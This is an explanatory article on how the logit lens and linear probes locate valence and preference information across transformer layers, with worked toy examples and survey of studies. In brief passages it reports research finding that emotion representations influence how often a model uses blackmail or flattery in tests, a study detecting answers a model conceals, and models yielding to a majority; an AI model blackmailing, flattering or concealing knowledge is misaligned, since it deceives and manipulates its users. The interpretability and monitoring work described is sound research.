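# Logit lens and linear probes for locating evaluative information across layers of language models

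## What does it mean to look for evaluative information in a layer?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It processes the input through dozens of layers of arithmetic, each of which produces long lists of numbers that researchers can record. Much of the information in these numbers concerns grammar or facts, but some is closer to an assessment, such as that a piece of news is bad or that a task should be avoided. Looking for evaluative information in a layer means asking whether that layer's numbers contain such an assessment, and in what form.

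Researchers mostly use two tools to look for evaluative information in a layer. The logit lens applies the model's final decoding step to the numbers from a middle layer and produces a ranked list of words. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train on labelled examples to predict one chosen property from the same numbers. The two tools often produce different results for the same layer.

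### How a transformer builds up its states

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, typically several thousand numbers long, and from then on keeps one vector at each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it, computes an update and adds the update back:

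h_next = h + F(h)

The update F(h) has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier token positions, and then a small feed-forward network (the MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, that the state at layer 20 equals the original token vector plus everything that twenty attention blocks and twenty MLPs have added. Because layers add to the state rather than overwrite it, information that layer 5 added can still be there at layer 30, even if no layer in between or afterwards uses it.

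Locating information in a model requires a token position as well as a layer, because attention moves information between positions. The state at the last token of a prompt may hold information about any earlier sentence, while the state at the first token cannot hold any about what follows. The same layer number can also mark different relative depths in different models. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, has 42 layers and OLMo-2-32B has 64, so layer 20 is near the middle of the first and less than a third of the way through the second.

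After the last layer the model normalises the vector, which means that it rescales the numbers to a standard overall size. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Out come the logits, one score per token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to one:

probability of token i = e^(logit i) / (sum of e^(logit j) over all tokens j)

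Only differences between logits matter here. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is e ≈ 2.7 times as probable, whatever the other tokens' logits are. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) have Gemma-2-9B play a game in which it must answer 1, 2 or 3 to collect points, and in some versions the prompt attaches pain to the answer 3. They subtract the logit of "3" from the logit of "2" to measure how far the model leans towards the painless option, which gives more detail than recording only the digit it printed.

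### Directions, and how a dot product reads them

One might hope that a particular number in the residual stream stands for "pleasant". Usually none does. As Barez and colleagues explain, no operation in the residual stream singles out its individual coordinates, so a property can lie along any direction in the space, spread over thousands of coordinates at once. The dot product is the standard way to read a direction: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Take a state of just three numbers, h = (2, −1, 3), and a direction v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) of length one. The reading is

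v · h = 0.6 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6

If v is the direction for "pleasant", a high reading along v means that the state has a lot of "pleasant" in it. This assumes that models represent properties as directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. Models also probably store more properties than the space has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular, and a reading along one picks up a little of the others.

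One of several ways to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, collected 56 short passages for each of four positive states (contentment, absorption in a task, relief, serenity) and four negative ones (distress, frustration, weariness, dread). They ran the passages through a model, averaged the hidden states at its middle layer, and subtracted the negative average from the positive one. They then removed the ten main patterns of variation in neutral text, so that the remaining direction would not track irrelevant features of the prose.

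A linear probe learns a direction by fitting weights to labels. Each row of the unembedding matrix is also a direction, since a logit is the dot product of that row with the final normalised state. The logit lens and the linear probe therefore do nearly the same arithmetic, but they differ in how the direction is chosen. The lens is limited to the directions the model uses for its output words, while the probe can use any direction that separates the labels.

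### Valence, preference and evaluation

Valence is how positive or negative something is represented as being. Grief and terror are different emotions, but both have negative valence. Using the term does not imply that a system has experiences. For example, a program that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable represents valence in this sense.

Preference is a model's tendency to choose one option over another. To measure it, researchers offer options in pairs, record many choices, and fit one utility score per option that best accounts for those choices, much as chess ratings summarise wins and losses. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with 64 activities, asking Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 which of two activities it would prefer for all 4,032 ordered pairs. Being trusted with something important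 scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. These scores are based on the model's stated preferences. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, instead give the model two tasks and let it choose which one to carry out, so their scores are based on something closer to behaviour.

Gilg and colleagues define an evaluative representation as an internal representation of how favourable the model, in its current context, takes something to be. A descriptive representation encodes what the thing is like. For example, a model may represent ice cream as good (evaluative) or as cold (descriptive). The distinction is hard to test because descriptions predict evaluations. If a model regularly turns down harmful requests, a direction that encodes only "harmful" will predict its choices very well.

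Gilg and colleagues require a candidate direction to do more than predict the model's choices across many tasks and contexts. Its reading for a given task must also change when the model's preference for that task changes, and pushing the model's internal state along the direction must change what the model chooses. The requirement that the reading change with the preference does most to distinguish evaluative information from descriptive information. For example, if we add a sentence to the prompt saying that the model adores cheese, a descriptive reading of a maths problem about cheese should stay roughly the same, because the problem hasn't changed, but an evaluative reading should rise.

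### Why researchers look

Researchers look for evaluative information in a layer partly to explain a model's choices. Bianco and Shiller start from Keeling and colleagues' finding that some models give up points in a game to avoid a stipulated pain. That behaviour could come from a crude reaction to the word "pain", a learned script about what decent people do, or an internal variable used to weigh pain against points, and it is impossible to tell which from the outputs alone.

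A more practical reason to look for evaluative information is monitoring. Sofroniew and colleagues found that internal representations of emotion concepts influence how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses blackmail or flattery in tests. Measuring these representations might give warning before the model writes any such text.

Evaluative information also comes up in the debate on AI welfare, which is about whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Berg and Kaiser define sentience as the capacity for valenced mental states and call it perhaps the most prominent candidate for what would give a system such interests. Gilg and colleagues write that, under some theories of consciousness, evaluative representations are necessary but not sufficient for experiences that feel good or bad.

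None of the measurements shows that a model has subjective experience. Representing how people in a text feel helps a network predict what they write, since a frustrated customer and a contented one write different sentences. This would be true whether or not the network felt anything itself. Sofroniew and colleagues describe "functional emotions" and explicitly say these do not imply subjective experience. Berg and Kaiser, whose experiments go furthest in linking valence to choice, still call the question of experience unclear.

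### Four things a study may be locating

"The model represents this as bad at layer 20" can mean at least four different things.

The evaluative information in a layer may be the valence of a word. In "I'm not feeling happy right now", the word "happy" is positive, and a reading at that token may also be positive, even though "not" negates the word.

Evaluative information may be about the valence of a described situation. Sofroniew and colleagues use the user message "I just took 8000mg of Tylenol and all my pain is gone!", which is cheerfully worded but describes a life-threatening dose. Changing 8000 to 1000 makes the message harmless. Since only one digit differs, a contrast between the readings for the two messages cannot come from the emotional vocabulary.

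Evaluative information in a layer may be about the emotional tone of the coming reply, which can differ from the user's tone. When an annoyed user writes "Your last response was completely unhelpful", a well-trained assistant answers calmly. To detect the reply's tone before the reply begins, Sofroniew and colleagues read the model's state at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the reply.

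Evaluative information may also be about the model's own preference between options, as in "Would you prefer to format data into tables or to be trusted with something important?" The model can favour one of these activities even if neither is emotional. Strictly, the preferences belong to the character the model is playing, and Gilg and colleagues show that a prompt asking for an evil character changes them.

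All four can differ within a single request. Suppose a user asks for a warm, cheerful letter that will trick a pensioner out of her savings. The words are positive, the situation is bad, the reply will probably be a polite refusal, and the task ranks near the bottom of the model's preferences. In most collections of training examples, these properties usually match, so sad passages use sad words, describe sad events and call for sympathetic replies. A direction fitted to such passages could be tracking any of these properties, and a name like "valence vector" or "sadness probe" does not establish which. Careful studies therefore include a lexical baseline, a classifier that sees only the words of the prompt. If it does as well as the probe, the probe has not been shown to find anything beyond vocabulary.

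### Three claims about a layer

Even after a study defines the evaluative information it is looking for, it can claim that the information can be read at a layer, that it is close to being put into words there, or that the model uses it there. Each claim needs its own evidence.

A successful probe shows that information can be read at a layer, meaning that some direction separates states with different labels. Barez and colleagues point out that the decoded property may be left over from earlier processing and never used again. They also warn that a failed probe does not show that the property is absent, since it may be present in a form that the probe cannot express.

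Lenses are used to find information that is close to being put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) use a Jacobian lens, a corrected form of the logit lens, to find concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize". The model is disposed to express these concepts, but not necessarily in the next token. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens listed "halfway" and "done" at intermediate layers, though neither word occurs in the prompt or the reply.

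Information can be readable without being close to words in this sense. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason in writing about how to cross a small grid. They cut the model off at many points in its reasoning and made it name its next move: up, down, left or right. At layer 15 of GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe predicted that move with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 at the positions they had selected, where guessing gives 0.25. When they instead used the move that the Jacobian lens ranked highest at that layer as the prediction, accuracy was 0.27. They had selected these positions because the lens put plenty of weight on direction words there, so it could show that the model was processing directions without showing which one it would choose.

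To show that the model uses information, researchers have to interfere with the computation. They have three common ways of doing it:

- In steering, they add a multiple of a chosen direction to the residual stream during a run, h ← h + εv, and measure how the output changes.
- In activation patching, they replace a state in one run with the corresponding state from another run and measure how the output changes.
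- In ablation, they remove a component of a state, such as its projection on one direction, h ← h − (v · h)v, and measure how the output changes.

In the three-number example, steering with ε = 2 raises the reading from 3.6 to 5.6. Ablation sets the reading to zero without changing anything perpendicular to v.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, give a clear example of information that can be read from a model but hardly matters when removed. They trained tiny two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where closing a bracket correctly requires knowing which one opened last. Probes could read from the residual stream how many brackets were open at each point, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Ablating the directions that carried this count did not lower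 the models' accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.97, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.01.

Even here, "unused" would be too strong. When Sharma and colleagues intervened inside the attention computation, they found that the same directions help determine where the model attends. An ablation may also have no effect because the model holds a second copy of the information elsewhere. Steering has the opposite weakness. A strong enough push can change the output through pathways the model does not ordinarily use, so a successful push shows that a direction can influence behaviour, but not that it normally does.

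## How does the logit lens turn an intermediate state into words?

A researcher writing under the name nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in August 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a blog post about OpenAI's GPT-2. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, a residual stream of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The transpose of the matrix that turns input tokens into vectors serves as the unembedding matrix. Vectors at both ends of the network can therefore be read as tokens, so nostalgebraist tried decoding the ones in between in the same way.

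The test text was part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. At each token position, nostalgebraist printed the top-ranked next token for a series of layers. The early candidates were mostly wrong but often sensible. After "175", where the abstract continues with "billion", one early candidate was "million". After "aut", the start of "autoregressive", an early candidate was "oreceptor", and later layers ranked the correct "oregressive" first. By the middle of the network, the model's final top token was usually near the top of the ranking.

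The lens's readouts almost never resembled the input, even after one layer. In GPT-2, the lens at the word "terrible" would show candidates for the next word rather than "terrible" itself. This limits what the lens can reveal about valence, because a state can contain a strong assessment at a position where the next word is just "the".

### The formula

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the lens from the update rule h_next = h + F(h). Applying the rule to every layer from ℓ onwards gives the model's output:

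logits = W_U norm(h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ) + all later updates)

Setting every update after h_ℓ to zero leaves

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Both norm and W_U come from the model itself, so the lens needs no training or labels. Applied after the last layer, the lens drops no updates, so it gives exactly the model's output.

The logit lens shows how a word's probability changes across layers, while the output gives only its final value. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model not to use a word can backfire, tracked the forbidden word's probability through a 28-layer model. The probability stayed near zero up to layer 21. It then rose to a peak around layer 25 and fell again when the model went on to obey, but kept rising when the model disobeyed. On prompts that called strongly for the word, it ended at 0.22 when the model obeyed and 0.86 when it disobeyed.

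The lens is often described as showing what the model would output if it had to answer at that layer. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) use this description in *PatchLens*, a browser tool that brings the method to non-experts, but they warn that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token and that information the model relies on later may not appear among the top tokens. In a workshop they ran, a philosophy student gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of male and female counterparts (king and queen, actor and actress) that ended with "pilot". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer's top token was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The earlier readouts suggest that a stereotype was available to the model, but they don't show that it affected the answer.

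As nostalgebraist points out, a network could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer without losing information, and the lens would then produce nonsense. Two things make this less likely. Each layer adds to the state, so leaving most of the state unchanged is easier than rewriting it. Training also usually penalises the sum of the squared weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. A single weight of 10 adds 100 to the sum, while ten weights of 1 add 10 in total. These pressures make it likely that layers share a set of directions, but they don't guarantee it.

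### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose a network has three coordinates, no normalisation and a vocabulary of three tokens, with these rows in its unembedding matrix:

- good = (1, 0, 0)
- bad = (−1, 0, 0)
- table = (0, 1, 0)

Positive text produces the early state (0, 0.5, 2), and negative text produces (0, 0.5, −2). The next layer adds the third coordinate to the first. For positive text, the late state is then (2, 0.5, 2), with logits of 2 for "good", −2 for "bad" and 0.5 for "table". The softmax turns these logits into the probabilities in the third row below.

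| State | good | bad | table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, positive text | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Early, negative text | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Late, positive text | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Late, negative text | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.18 |

The two early readouts are identical even though the early states differ by 4 in the third coordinate, because no token has a component along that coordinate. A probe with the direction (0, 0, 1) would separate the states perfectly. The second layer only moves the valence to where the output tokens do have components, but someone who had only the lens might conclude that the network computes the valence in that layer.

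A real vocabulary has far more tokens than the residual stream has coordinates, so few directions leave every logit unchanged. But a direction that encodes valence may change the logits of thousands of unrelated tokens by small amounts, in which case the top-ranked tokens show nothing about valence. Normalisation also affects the logits, because it rescales the state by its overall size. If the toy network divided each state by its root mean square, the logit of "table" would be 1.73 for the state (0, 0.5, 0) but only 0.42 for (0, 0.5, 2). The hidden coordinate would therefore change the probabilities, but they would be the same whether it was 2 or −2.

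In a related case from the 2020 post, the test text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and later began to repeat it. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low in the lens readouts until the last few layers. Those readouts could have been accurate, because the later position may not have contained the information until attention copied it from the first "plasma". In the toy network, by contrast, the state that the lens decodes does contain the information.

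### From readouts to a valence curve

Ranked lists of tokens are hard to compare across dozens of layers and hundreds of prompts. To get one number per layer, researchers can choose a set P of positive anchor words and a set N of negative ones, and compute

valence(ℓ) = mean of log p_ℓ(i) over P − mean of log p_ℓ(j) over N

where p_ℓ is the probability that the lens gives at layer ℓ. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, uses this score on the final output of three small models to measure the effects of activation patching. Applying the score to the lens readout at every layer gives a valence curve.

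The softmax denominator is the same for all tokens, so it cancels, and the score becomes

valence(ℓ) = (mean row of W_U for P − mean row for N) · norm(h_ℓ)

This is the dot product of the normalised state with one fixed direction. An anchor-word curve is in effect a linear probe that takes its weights from the vocabulary instead of from labelled examples. In the toy network, with "good" and "bad" as anchors, the curve starts at 0 for both texts, then goes to 4 for the positive text and −4 for the negative one.

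The cancellation also means that the score doesn't depend on how likely the anchors are overall. If "good" has a probability of 0.5 and "bad" 0.01, the score is about 3.9, the same as if their probabilities were one in a million and one in fifty million. A curve can therefore climb steeply at a layer where no valence word ranks near the top. Plotting the anchors' total probability next to the curve would show such cases.

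The choice of anchors also affects the score. Venkatesh's positive anchors include "congratulations", "thrilled" and "proud". The negative anchors are "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry", most of which are flat rather than negative. They suit a reply to dull news better than a reply to a rejection letter, so the score partly measures how warm the coming reply is. Venkatesh repeated the measurement with two other anchor sets to test how much this matters. The table gives the average results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, where each number is the score after good or bad news minus the score after a neutral version of the same message.

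| Some of the negative anchors | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| okay, noted, sorry | +4.82 | −3.96 |
| unfortunately, sadly, regret | +3.11 | −9.15 |
| failed, rejected, denied | +4.98 | −7.68 |

The sign is the same for every anchor set, in the other two models too, but the sizes are much less stable. With the original anchors, good news moves the score slightly more than bad news does, but with the second set bad news moves it about three times as much. The ranking of prompts by how emotional they are also depends on the anchor set, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.87. An anchor-word curve is therefore decent evidence for the direction of a shift but poor evidence that one polarity is stronger than the other. With the third set, there is also a risk of false negative scores from a model that merely repeats words from the prompt, because some of the bad-news prompts contain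 the word "rejected".

Words that span several tokens cause a different distortion. The lens decodes one next token at a time, so it cannot give the probability of a whole word such as "grief-stricken". Venkatesh leaves out such words, so the anchor list changes from model to model. *Semantic Gravity Wells* scores a word by its first token, but many words can share a first token, as "trem" may begin "tremble" or "tremendous". A word can also have separate tokens for its forms with and without a capital letter or a leading space, and a list that includes only one of them misses part of the word's probability.

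Lincroft and colleagues found that the lens works best when the text has a single predictable next token. A good place to read valence is just before a reply, where "congratulations" and "sorry" are both plausible next words. In the middle of a sentence, grammar alone may make both so unlikely that the difference between them means little.

### Decoding a direction instead of a state

Researchers also multiply the unembedding matrix W_U by a direction v, usually one they found by comparing averages over labelled texts. Ignoring normalisation, the product W_U v gives the change in each logit when v is added to the final state. In the toy network, the direction (1, 0, 0) raises the logit of "good" by 1 and lowers that of "bad" by 1. The direction (0, 0, 1) changes no logit, although it is the one that separates positive from negative text in the early layer.

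Decoding a state gives probabilities for the next token at one position in one text. Decoding a direction, which isn't tied to any particular text, gives only relative scores for tokens. The lowest-scoring tokens are as informative as the highest, because the opposite direction would raise them.

Sofroniew and colleagues decoded twelve of their emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in this way. They had built each vector from the model's average state on stories about one emotion. These are the first tokens on their lists for five of the vectors:

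| Vector | Raises most | Lowers most |
|---|---|---|
| desperate | desperate, desper, urgent, bankrupt | pleased, amusing, enjoying |
| proud | proud, proud, pride, prid | worse, urg, urgent |
| sad | mour, grief, tears, lonely | !", excited, excitement |
| afraid | panic, trem, terror, paran | enthusi, enthusiasm, anno |
| surprised | incred, shock, stun, stamm | dignity, apo, tonight |

The "desperate" vector raises the logits of "urgent" and "bankrupt" as well as its own name, so it covers the circumstances of desperation, not just synonyms. It also lowers the logits of "pleased" and "enjoying", which suggests that part of the vector is general negative valence. However, the table shows only the vectors' direct effect on the output. Sofroniew and colleagues took the vectors from about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the remaining layers could turn them into something else.

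Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Google's Gemma 2 27B and found that its token lists were noisier and more multilingual than Claude's. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), covers six Gemma 2 models. Hollowell counted a vector as on-theme if at least two of its top five tokens related to emotion, and had a Claude session grade them. By this standard, 56 of 72 vectors were on-theme.

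The readout for "calm" failed in five of the six models because its top tokens were generally positive but didn't name calm. In the base version of the 9B model, the top tokens for "guilty" included the German "deswegen" and "deshalb" ("therefore") and the Czech "kvůli" ("because of"). The grader counted none of these as related to emotion, although words about causes would fit a direction related to blame. A failed readout may therefore mean that the direction encodes something broader than the named emotion, or something related to it.

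In the same follow-up, Hollowell extracted emotion vectors at every layer and recorded where each emotion's own word ranked among the 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary. This was possible for the 140 of 171 emotions whose name is a single token. In the 2B and 9B models, the median word ranked in the top few thousand from the first layer. In both 27B models, it started near rank 128,000, about where a random direction would put it, and entered the top 10,000 only at layer 23 of 46. But valence was available before any layer had run. Vectors that Hollowell built from the 27B models' input token vectors alone correlated at 0.48 with human valence ratings. As in the toy network, the early directions carried information about valence that could not be read from their output-vocabulary rankings.

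Hollowell notes that these ranks describe the decoded direction, not the logits the model would produce at that layer. It is debatable whether to normalise a direction at all, since the final normalisation is designed for a state. Gemma's version first divides the whole vector by one number, which leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged. It then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned weight, which can change the ranking. Hollowell included this step for the layer-by-layer ranks but not for the lists of top tokens.

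Decoding a direction can also reveal that it contains something unintended. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compares emotion vectors from stories with those from photographs of faces. Halfway through Qwen3-VL, the "anger" vector from photographs raises the scores of words for a suit and for family roles. The photographs of angry people probably had such things in common, so the averaged vector included them along with anger.

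### Reading states while steering valence

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the lens on states rather than directions. They steered Llama 3.1-8B by adding a valence direction at every layer and token position, and decoded the states in layers 18 to 31, the last 14 of its 32 layers. With positive steering, "nice" appeared among the top tokens at layer 21 and "sounds" at layers 24 and 30. With negative steering, the top tokens at layer 18 included fragments such as "orrow" and "ocaust". These look like the ends of "sorrow" and "Holocaust", but "orrow" could equally come from "tomorrow" or "borrow".

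The word "unfortunately" is harder to classify. It appeared under positive steering, at layers 18 and 21, when the prompt was a harmful request. Sun and colleagues list it among the positive-sentiment tokens, while Venkatesh's second anchor set counts it as negative. It most likely opens a polite refusal, which would make it a negative word used in a friendly way. A score based on those anchor words would have recorded the positive shift as negative.

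None of these sentiment words was still among the top tokens at layer 31. The negative readouts are also weaker evidence than the positive ones, because steering towards negative valence at this strength pushed 84 to 94% of the model's replies outside its normal range of text. The fragments at layer 18 may therefore come from the model breaking down rather than from negative valence.

The positive readouts have a subtler problem. Leaving normalisation aside, the logits of a steered state are

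W_U(h + εv) = W_U h + ε W_U v

The second term is the decoded direction itself, so the word "nice" at layer 21 may come partly from the vector Sun and colleagues added rather than from anything the model computed in response to it. Decoding v alone at the same layer would show how much of the readout the added vector explains.

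## Why does the logit lens fail in some layers and models?

The logit lens worked well on GPT-2. In 2021, nostalgebraist tried it on GPT-Neo, a similar family of models from EleutherAI, and got almost nothing useful. Belrose and colleagues had the same trouble with BLOOM and Meta's OPT-125M. Some causes of these failures distort the readouts of all texts in nearly the same way, so comparing two texts at the same layer removes most of the error. Other causes produce errors that remain even in a careful comparison.

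### Features that change direction between layers

The logit lens assumes that a feature lies along the same direction in a middle layer as at the output, but the architecture doesn't require this. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding matrix. Earlier layers can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, which researchers call representational drift.

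Drift can make a readout wrong as well as uninformative. Suppose the three-coordinate toy network produced the early state (−0.5, 0.5, 2) for positive text and (0.5, 0.5, −2) for negative text. The next layer still adds the third coordinate to the first, so the late states are (1.5, 0.5, 2) and (−1.5, 0.5, −2), which the lens decodes correctly. But at the early layer, the lens ranks "bad" above "good" for the positive text. A valence curve would start with the wrong sign and then cross zero, which would look like a change in the model's evaluation of the text. Comparing the two texts wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both early readouts are reversed.

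To measure drift, Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of different layers. A covariance matrix records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together across texts, so two layers that use the same directions for the same features should have similar matrices. In Pythia 12B, after they removed two extreme coordinates, the similarity fell smoothly with the distance between layers. They also trained a correction for each layer and tried it on the other layers. The corrections transferred worse between layers with less similar covariances (rank correlation −0.78), so drift affects how well a decoder works.

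The problem is severe in some larger and more recent models. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, compared the logit lens with trained lenses on the 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and OLMo2. From layer 1 onwards, the trained lenses ranked the model's eventual top token first at about 20% of positions. The logit lens almost never did so until the final phase of processing, when the model writes its predicted token into the output directions. Across eight models, this phase averaged about a fifth of the layers. It was hardly any longer in deeper models, so the logit lens may work in a smaller share of their layers.

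Some of the trained lenses' correct predictions at early layers are probably just guesses at common words. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that a trained lens on the first layer of Pythia-6.9B ranked one of the ten most common tokens first more than 75% of the time, and that almost 80% of these predictions changed by the final layer. Early states therefore contain next-token information that the logit lens can't decode, but this isn't evidence that they contain anything as specific as a judgement.

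### The average contribution of later layers

The logit lens sets every later layer's update to zero. Belrose and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary choice, because the later layers may add a vector that is far from zero on average. The model's predictions can depend on this constant average, which the lens leaves out.

Suppose the last layer of the toy network adds (0, 2, 0) to every state, regardless of the text. For positive text, the lens gives "good" a probability of 0.81 just before that layer, but the model's output gives "table" 0.62 and "good" 0.37.

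If we ignore normalisation, this omission changes each token's logit by the same amount for every text, so it cancels when we subtract one text's readout from another's at the same layer. The amount changes from layer to layer, because the lens leaves out fewer updates at later layers, so a single text's valence curve can rise or fall even if the valence in the states stays the same. Subtracting a neutral text's curve, as Venkatesh did with the final output, mostly avoids this.

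The evidence for this cause is less direct than for drift. On GPT-Neo, nostalgebraist got somewhat better readouts by running each state through the model's last layer before decoding it, which restores one of the missing updates. Belrose and colleagues tried skipping single layers of Pythia 6.9B. Only the first layer was crucial, and skipping any other barely changed prediction quality. But the lens skips all later layers at once, and the small effects of skipping each one can add up.

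### A few very large coordinates

In many transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream have values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) describes these massive activations as well documented. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) traced them to the feed-forward block of the first layer in LLaMA, GPT-2 and Qwen models. The large values persist from layer to layer. In Pythia 12B, two extreme coordinates first appeared at layer 4.

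Unusually large coordinate values distort the lens through normalisation. Suppose the toy network has a fourth coordinate that no output token uses, and the lens divides each state by its root mean square. The state (2, 0.5, 2, 0) then gives "good" a probability of 0.71 and "bad" 0.04. If the fourth coordinate is 100 instead of 0, the probabilities are 0.35 and 0.32. The token ranking stays the same, but the valence score drops from 2.8 to 0.08. If a later layer removes the large value, the score rises again, and a researcher could mistake that layer for the one where the model computes the valence. If some output tokens have components along the large coordinate, the ranking changes too.

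*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) shows how much these coordinates can matter. The study tries to identify answers that a model knows but conceals by taking dot products between the model's states and a fitted direction. In Gemma-3, rescaling every coordinate to the same mean and spread raised the recognition score from 0.389 to 0.735. This result is for a fitted direction rather than the logit lens, but both methods depend on dot products with the state.

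### Tokens that the lens favours

The lens can also favour some tokens in every context. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's lens probability over a large sample of text, did the same for the model's output, and compared the two averages:

bias(ℓ) = sum over tokens i of p(i) × log2( p(i) / q_ℓ(i) )

Here p(i) is the token's average probability in the output, and q_ℓ(i) is its average probability under the lens at layer ℓ. An unbiased lens would have a bias of zero bits. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. Each bit is a factor of two, so on a geometric average, the lens gave the tokens that the model tends to predict about 1/16 to 1/32 of their output probability. For comparison, the same measure between the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B is 0.0068 bits.

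The logit lens's probabilities move in a predictable direction across layers, which a rational forecaster's probabilities shouldn't do. Belrose and colleagues therefore conclude that we can't treat the readouts as a belief that the model updates on new evidence.

The tokens the lens favours depend on the model. Gupta and colleagues found that the top tokens in early layers were mostly outside the thousand most common ones, probably because most of the vocabulary is too. GPT-2's final step includes a fixed term that favours common tokens. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported a correlation of 0.66 between this term and the logarithm of a token's frequency. Subtracting the term worsened the logit lens's rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910, so token frequency accounted for much of the lens's apparent early success.

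*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) gives a more recent example, from a language model with an adapter that turns each image patch into a vector the model processes like a token. In pictures that contained a cat and no dog, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on the cat patches until about layer 45. To correct for this, the study measured how often "dog" ranked above "cat" on dog patches and subtracted how often it did so on cat patches. By this measure, the lens was weak and unstable before about layer 50.

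Valence needs the same control, since "good" is a far more common word than "dreadful". A study can compare how often "sad" outscores "happy" on sad texts with how often it does so on happy texts, rather than testing sad texts alone.

### Readouts that repeat the input

Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token. This probably happens because the residual stream starts as the input token's vector and each layer only adds to it. If a model uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, the input token's vector usually has a large dot product with its own row of that matrix, so the input token ranks high until later updates outweigh it.

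Using one matrix for both embedding and unembedding doesn't make it inevitable that the logit lens will echo the input token, since GPT-2 does this and almost never showed the echo. In a model that does echo, finding "terrible" in the readout at the word "terrible" shows only what the input word was. The echo can be detected by counting how often the top token matches the input token at each layer.

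### What still holds in current models

The measurements on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT are several years old, but studies from 2026 show that the lens still fails in many layers, to an extent that varies widely between models. Dimofte and colleagues had models reason about a grid and measured how strongly the logit lens brought up words for directions at each layer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal peaked at layer 13. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it was flat from layer 0 to layer 33, so the lens gave no information about where the model processes directions.

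*Silent Dissent* (2026) tested whether models that give in to a majority still represent the concept behind their original answer. In Qwen3.6-27B, the logit lens could decode that concept near the output. In a Gemma model, it ranked the concept above a control concept but mostly outside the top 100 tokens, so someone reading only the top ten would usually have missed it.

The middle layers can be hard to decode even when a model has only two possible answers. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration of Zero-Shot LLM Fake-News Detectors* (2026) had models classify news as real or fake by answering A or B. In the middle layers, the top token was often an ordinary word rather than either letter, and the useful signal was in the upper layers.

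### Evaluations that the lens misses or imitates

The logit lens can rank only single tokens, even if a layer's directions match the output perfectly, so it cannot directly show a judgement such as "harmless but a waste of time", which has no token of its own.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents an experimental "oracle lens", a model trained to describe a state in short phrases. On a message about a toxic dose of acetaminophen (Tylenol), it produced "that's dangerous!" before the assistant had replied. A list of single tokens might include "dangerous", but it wouldn't show what the word applied to.

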